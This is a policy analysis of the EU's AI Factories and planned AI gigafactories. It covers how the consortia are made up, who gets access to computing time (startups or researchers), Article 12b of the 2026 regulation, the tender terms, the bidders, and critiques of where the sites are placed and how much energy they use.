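Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) is the most systematic test of whether the AI Factories suit business. It covers the thirteen factories EuroHPC selected before October 2025. The researchers compared the machines and access terms, sorted the partner organisations by type, and assessed how strong the surrounding regions are in research and industry.

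Research organisations dominated the thirteen consortia. Only two had no university or research partner, while slightly more than half had a partner from the private sector or one that supported companies. Three factories offered links to investors or other funders, and one offered money to test a concept. Nine covered at least five industries, which interface took as a sign that they were general computing centres with little connection to local business.

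The researchers concluded that the AI Factories were well suited to public research. Companies would probably use them to build prototypes and adapt existing models, but would struggle to grow on them, because grants are short and firms cannot buy more capacity on demand. The researchers also saw a gap in the EU's plans, which offer little to a company that has outgrown the AI Factories but is too small for the much larger gigafactories.

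The evidence on access terms is stronger than the evidence on consortium partners. A twelve-month limit affects every company that applies, whoever runs the machine. But a consortium with many universities may still serve many startups, and interface did not measure how many hours each group used.

Supporters of the factories can also reply that the company services are meant for prototyping. A young firm testing whether its idea works may need 50,000 GPU hours and an engineer's advice, and has little use for a long contract. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes the factories and their partner centres as offering small firms free, customised support. Two EU-funded projects add to this support. MINERVA gives technical help with AI and FF+ offers funding to small companies, according to the programme of EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026). Tilde used an FF+ project to tune its model.

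Interface largely agrees. It considers the factories best placed to help firms test an idea before they invest in their own machines or pay for a commercial service. But it criticizes EU leaders for expecting the same factories to produce commercial growth across Europe, which would also take private investment and longer-term computing.

### How host countries strike the balance

Because host countries and their partners control at least half of each machine, a startup's prospects depend partly on national policy.

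In January 2024, Per Öster of CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, told Science|Business that 20% of Finland's share of the machine was open to companies. Companies that published their results or worked with academics used it for free, and others paid.

Companies applying for the Union share of LUMI go through EuroHPC's calls instead, as LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* explains. A startup can get free time through these calls and keep its results private. The Finnish terms of 2024 allowed this only if the startup worked with academics. A large company working alone would have to pay to keep its results private under either system.

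Finland also uses its share for big open projects. In 2025 its national call gave 1.5 million GPU hours to OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open European language models. That is about as much as Tilde needed for its main training run.

German law seemed to limit how companies could use JUPITER, which the Jülich Research Centre hosts. The centre's head, Thomas Lippert, said in January 2024 that the country might have to change its rules before companies could use the machine without publishing their results. Tilde and Dragon LLM have since worked on JUPITER, but both are foreign firms with European backing, so their access doesn't show what a German company may keep secret when it uses Germany's share.

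Germany's other early AI Factory, HammerHAI, was the only one of the thirteen in interface's study to target engineering and manufacturing exclusively. It is based in Stuttgart, in a region known for its car industry.

The German government of the time also preferred to leave the most advanced models to business. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, its research minister, said that no state or group of states could match what companies like Microsoft and Google invest. She was arguing against a huge public AI project of the kind CAIRNE's Holger Hoos wanted, but her point is also a reason to doubt that EuroHPC could give a European company the computing power of its American rivals.

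Spain and Sweden differ in who runs their AI factories. Interface classed the Barcelona factory as government-led, with partners that all come from other countries and include no universities or research institutes. This makes Barcelona look less academic than it is, because its host, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, does a lot of research itself. Research institutions lead Sweden's MIMER factory, and most of its partners are universities and research organisations, yet its target industries include video games, a Swedish strength. Interface expects consortia like MIMER's to be better at training people and sharing knowledge than at helping companies sell things.

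### Do the products repay the public?

Under the current calls for companies, a startup that succeeds owes EuroHPC no money. Any return has to come indirectly, through taxes, jobs or better products.

TildeOpen is a good example of an indirect return. Anyone can download it, so a Latvian school or a rival company can benefit without paying Tilde. But the Grand Challenge asked for openness, unlike the ordinary startup calls. A firm that uses free computing time to train a private model may give the public much less.

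The value of a grant also depends on what the firm would have done without it. If the firm would have rented the same processors commercially, the public has only paid its cloud bill. Interface chose Poland for its interviews partly to test this, because AI firms there start from harder conditions than in many other European countries. Tilde and Unbabel have described how they used their hours, but their accounts cannot establish what either firm would have done without them.

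Draghi's equity options would give the public a direct claim on a startup's value. They would be particularly useful if foreign investors bought a successful startup. This could well happen, since Draghi notes that European AI firms often look abroad for money. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, argues in *Draghi's Plan* that sharing revenue in this way could help make public investment legitimate.

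The scheme makes more sense for large grants than for small ones. If a GPU hour is worth €2, a full Fast Lane grant is worth €100,000. Negotiating share options with hundreds of young firms over grants of that size could use up much of the return, and would slow down a process that EuroHPC has tried to make quick. Tilde's 1.5 million hours would be worth €3 million, which could justify the legal work.

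Strong startups might avoid the scheme. A founder who expects to succeed and can raise money would often rather pay a cloud company than give up shares, so the public could end up holding options in the weaker firms. Royalties on sales would have a similar effect.

Draghi's plan could benefit scientists because the computing centres would reinvest the proceeds, so a successful startup would help to pay for machines that researchers also use. Scientists would have to wait for that money, though, because a startup uses its computing time at the start and may take years to make a profit, if it ever does.

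## Who uses the machines, and what the gigafactory rules change

Giving a company time on a public supercomputer takes time from researchers only if the machine is full. If some of its processors are idle, the company can use them without reducing the time available for research, because unused computing time can't be saved for later. The dispute over how to divide time between researchers and companies therefore depends partly on how busy the machines are.

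### How busy are they?

By January 2026 EuroHPC had awarded 145,161,896 node hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a set of slides. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and on EuroHPC's machines a node with graphics processors usually has about four of them. The slides do not break the total down by call or between companies and academics, and they do not cover rejected applications or unused hours.

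The machines then in operation had 23,466 nodes, which could supply about 206 million node hours a year running nonstop. The Union's share, at 35% to 50%, would be 72 to 103 million. All the time EuroHPC had awarded since the first machines opened in December 2021 therefore equals roughly 1.4 to 2 years of that share. Several of the biggest machines opened well after 2021, so EuroHPC had much less time to award in the early years. It may also have left a good deal of its time unawarded.

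Scientists and startups don't always need the same hardware. Two-thirds of the nodes have no graphics processors, so a climate model running on them doesn't use the processors a startup needs to train a language model. The two groups compete mainly for the 30,324 graphics processors on the remaining nodes. There is some evidence of queues for these, since Tilde's training run on LUMI was delayed partly by waits for processors. EuroHPC was also about to add another 27,104 on JUPITER and two other new machines. That growth could give companies more hours without reducing the hours scientists already had, although scientists would have liked the new hours too.

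One very large award went to a project that includes both universities and companies. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM received over 10 million GPU hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, as much as two hundred full Fast Lane grants. It was the first AI project that EuroHPC admitted as strategic for the Union. The project is using the time to prepare open models, which researchers can study and startups can adapt, for all the EU's official languages.

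Strategic projects draw on the same part of the Union share as the older calls that most scientists use. An award of this size could therefore leave a university physicist with less computing time than dozens of small startup grants would, even though much of the work is academic.

### From InvestAI to the tender

The gigafactories are meant to add far more capacity. Von der Leyen planned up to five of them when she announced InvestAI in February 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). In April the Commission made them a central part of its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make the EU a leading AI region. Investors submitted 76 expressions of interest.

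The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) provided the legal basis for gigafactories in January 2026. The Council wanted larger sites because it expected that even the most advanced AI Factories would be able to develop mainly "middle-range" models.

The regulation changes little for the older machines. It adds startups and scale-ups (young firms that are growing fast) to the main users named in Article 16. It does not amend Article 18, so paid commercial use of those machines is still limited to 20% of the Union's time.

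EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven planned sites into two groups and measure their size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| For each site | Medium-scale (four sites) | Large-scale (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
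| Firm Union money | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible Union money after 2027 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

A medium-scale gigafactory could open at about the size of JUPITER, the most powerful AI Factory. It would reach the scale its name implies only after an expansion that depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Governments have not yet agreed on that budget.

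### Who is bidding

All bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC first moved the deadline to 3 December, after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That report appeared three weeks before the original deadline, and bidders on large contracts often submit at the last moment, so the lack of bids at that point is weak evidence of how many wanted to take part. On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium-scale sites until February. Governments needed the extra time to complete their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

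Several groups have announced plans for AI gigafactories. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton are bidding together for one with sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia and a fourth to come in Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). The Spanish bid includes Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the state technology company SETT, the Catalan government and Multiverse Computing, the Grand Challenge runner-up. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) plans to join a consortium, and České Radiokomunikace wants to build a Czech site, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne* (2026).

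Neither the Nordic-Baltic group nor the Spanish one names a university among its members. This is a considerable change in who runs the machines, because universities and research organisations dominate the AI Factory consortia that Interface studied.

### What Article 12b gives the public

Under Article 12b of the 2026 regulation, the Union may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or commit in advance to buying computing time worth that much. One or more participating states must at least match the Union's contribution. The consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs. The Union and the states each get access time in proportion to what they pay.

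If a large-scale gigafactory had €3 billion of computing equipment, the Union could contribute up to €510 million and the states would add another €510 million, for a total of €1.02 billion, or 34% of the equipment's cost. If computing time were divided in proportion to funding, the Union and the states would hold about a third of the hours, and the consortium could sell the rest. On EuroHPC's existing machines, by contrast, the Union and the host countries share all the computing time.

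In practice the public share could be well below a third. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time, and each consortium sets its own price per chip-hour in its bid. That price has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and chips, and leave a profit. EuroHPC estimates that building and running a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. If the consortium in the example priced its hours to bring in €5 billion over the contract, €1.02 billion would buy about 20% of them. A discount of a fifth would raise this to about 25%. EuroHPC expects large discounts and considers price when scoring bids.

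Only €200 million of the Union's money for each large site is firmly committed. Once states match it, the combined sum would buy 8% of the hours in this example. The consortium might respond by building a smaller site, which would raise the percentage but not the number of hours.

Buying computing time benefits taxpayers because payments begin only when the site is ready to operate, and then run for five years, so the consortium bears the risk of delays and failed construction. But the purchased time ends with the contract, unless a substantial upgrade extends it. If the Union had paid for equipment instead, it would have owned part of the machine, and would have received further computing time equal to the equipment's remaining value when it handed that part over to the consortium.

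### Who gets the public hours

The Union's share of computing time is free for broadly the same users as on the older machines: public bodies, companies taking part in certain EU-funded research, and SMEs doing private innovation. The Council added scale-ups, which can have too many staff to count as SMEs.

EU-funded research and innovation projects also get reserved capacity, with guaranteed availability and scheduling priority. Under the 2024 text, only startups and SMEs had such a guarantee. The guarantee depends on EU project funding, so a company in an EU-funded project benefits, while a university group with only national funding gets free access but no reserved capacity. The Council did not specify the size of the reserve. It must come from the Union's time, which is at most 17% of the total in the example, even if time is allocated according to equipment costs.

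The Governing Board must also monitor who uses the Union's computing time and correct any "significant imbalance" between types of user relative to demand. If startups made 60% of the requests and received 60% of the hours, there would be no imbalance. Startups that abandoned their applications would not be counted in those figures.

This safeguard is also awkwardly worded. The Council refers to a clause for the types of user, but that clause describes them only by where they live or are established. Public bodies and SMEs appear in the next clause. The Council presumably meant the rule to cover researchers and companies, but a board could apply it only to imbalances between countries.

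Any change to the access conditions needs the support of the Commission, which votes on the Union's behalf, and of at least 55% of the participating EU states, representing 65% of those states' population. The Commission or a large enough group of governments can therefore block a shift towards either academic research or startups and industry.

The services covered by the tender also affect the split. EuroHPC is buying two main packages. One is a managed platform for developing and training models, which it considers particularly relevant to scientists and AI developers. The other is a set of ready-made AI services, such as translation or access to an existing model, for public administrations and SMEs without their own specialists. The first contract divides the public hours equally between the two packages at the medium-scale sites, and gives 60% to the platform and 40% to the ready-made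 services at the large sites. EuroHPC can adjust this mix by up to 10% at the start and more freely in later contracts.

So 40–50% of the initial public time comes in a form that is of little use to a group training its own model. Research institutions that want direct control of the hardware can get it within the platform package, but EuroHPC pays the platform price for those hours even if the researchers use none of the extra software. Very large training runs also need thousands of processors at once. Consortia only have to provide such a block "on a best-efforts basis", so a group could have enough hours and still struggle to train a leading model.

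### Why transferred time goes to startups

Article 12b lets EU states give EuroHPC some of their hours on supercomputers, AI Factories or gigafactories. Those hours become part of the Union's time, and EuroHPC must use them primarily for research or innovation by startups and SMEs.

The Council justifies the transfers by the "ever-growing demand for AI computing facilities", but does not explain why startups should come before scientists. One plausible reason is that host countries already use their own share for national universities, while a startup in a country without a large machine has fewer alternatives. The preference also fits the Commission's aim of helping small firms grow across the EU.

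Researchers may lose little from these transfers, which are voluntary and use time that a state has not already committed, so no scientist has to give up an existing allocation. Scientists waiting for time might still have wanted those hours, though. States also have little incentive to donate time, since it does not count towards what they owe EuroHPC.

The preference for startups does not cover all donated computing time. The Council sets no such priority when a state uses certain EU funds to build a powerful national machine and gives EuroHPC time on it. States may also donate time to projects building open frontier models, and EuroHPC selects these projects through an EU-wide competition. Work like OpenEuroLLM's, which is useful to both researchers and companies, therefore has a separate way to get time on the new machines.

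### Global cloud companies as customers

Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, thinks the gigafactories look more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than the AI Factories did. Whether they are a subsidy depends largely on the price EuroHPC pays for computing time. If it pays less than other customers for hours that researchers and small firms use, it has made a good purchase. But its promise to buy also helps a consortium borrow money and find other customers, and the consortium keeps much of that benefit.

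EuroHPC describes the public buyers as an "anchor customer", meaning a large buyer whose early commitment makes a project easier to finance. It expects the arrangement to bring in more than €20 billion of private investment (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe" (Quartz, 2026).

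EuroHPC allows global cloud companies, as well as the public buyers, to be anchor customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the customers large enough to make such a site viable probably include the companies whose dominance in Europe the EU wants to reduce. They may run their own services on the capacity they rent, and those services may be exempt from the gigafactory's general sovereignty rules, which include keeping data in the EU.

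As safeguards, the rules require that an organisation under EU control lead each consortium, that the site screen its users, including those who come through a cloud company, and that consortia plan to widen their European customer base over time. A public body must also approve access agreements with foreign entities that might threaten the Union's interests. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked for a stricter rule, which would exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud provider held a dominant position. Requiring an EU-controlled leader partly meets that request, but it does not stop a foreign company from renting much of the site.

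The contract guarantees the public hours, so the arrangement matters more for European startups that have outgrown free access. They would have to buy time on the commercial part of the site, where an American cloud company might already have reserved most of the processors. But if no such company signed up and the consortium failed to raise the money, nobody would get new hours. The Commission's choice is defensible if the plans to diversify are enforceable, but EuroHPC asks only for a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" and sets no minimum European share.

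### Location, design and demand

In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) examined whether the EU was building in the right places. They ranked European regions by AI publications, patents and investment in AI startups. Only three of the first thirteen AI Factories, one in France and two in Germany, were in the top 20 regions. Nine were going to sites that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer. Only the Swedish and Finnish factories had energy prices broadly comparable with those of AI centres in the United States and China.

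The distance from AI talent is the weaker criticism, because people can use these machines remotely, as ELLIS argued in 2023. Kyosovska and Renda accept that remote access could justify the locations and note that American computing sites are also often far from the main centres of talent. The energy criticism is stronger, because the sites may each use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Kyosovska and Renda recommended concentrating the gigafactories where power is clean and efficient. EuroHPC instead expects sites in at least seven countries, and a government must promise money before its country can host one. National budgets will therefore affect where gigafactories are built as much as electricity prices do, although the Nordic-Baltic bid would put at least part of one where CEPS found conditions best.

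Kyosovska and Renda worried about dependence on Nvidia, which sells chips and the software and networking around them. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies for bidders. This widens the choice, but all three companies are American. EuroHPC wants each site to run a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of opening, but it only encourages the use of European chips.

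They also warned that private partners might favour profitable work over open research, and that the sites might produce only a few proprietary models. They proposed reserving some of the computing time for open models. Two months later, the Council allowed EuroHPC to give free time to open frontier models but did not require anyone to reserve it.

Demand is the largest uncertainty. Kyosovska and Renda noted that only 13.5% of European enterprises used AI in 2024, against an EU target of 75% by 2030. Use has spread since then, but a company can use AI heavily without needing a gigafactory. If it subscribes to an American chatbot, it adds to demand for computing wherever the supplier chooses to run its models. Open Future argues that by building ahead of demand, the EU is steering European AI towards methods that need very large machines.

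The Commission can answer that European firms will not develop large models if they have to wait for the computers, and that sites on this scale take years to build. The phased design limits how much the Union could lose if the plan proves wrong, since it has firmly committed only €1 billion of a possible €5 billion. The Union can still adjust the mix of services in later contracts if researchers need more of the platform or small firms need more of the ready-made tools. The consortium is less flexible because it must fill the commercial part of the site from the start, and the customers readiest to sign may be the global cloud companies.
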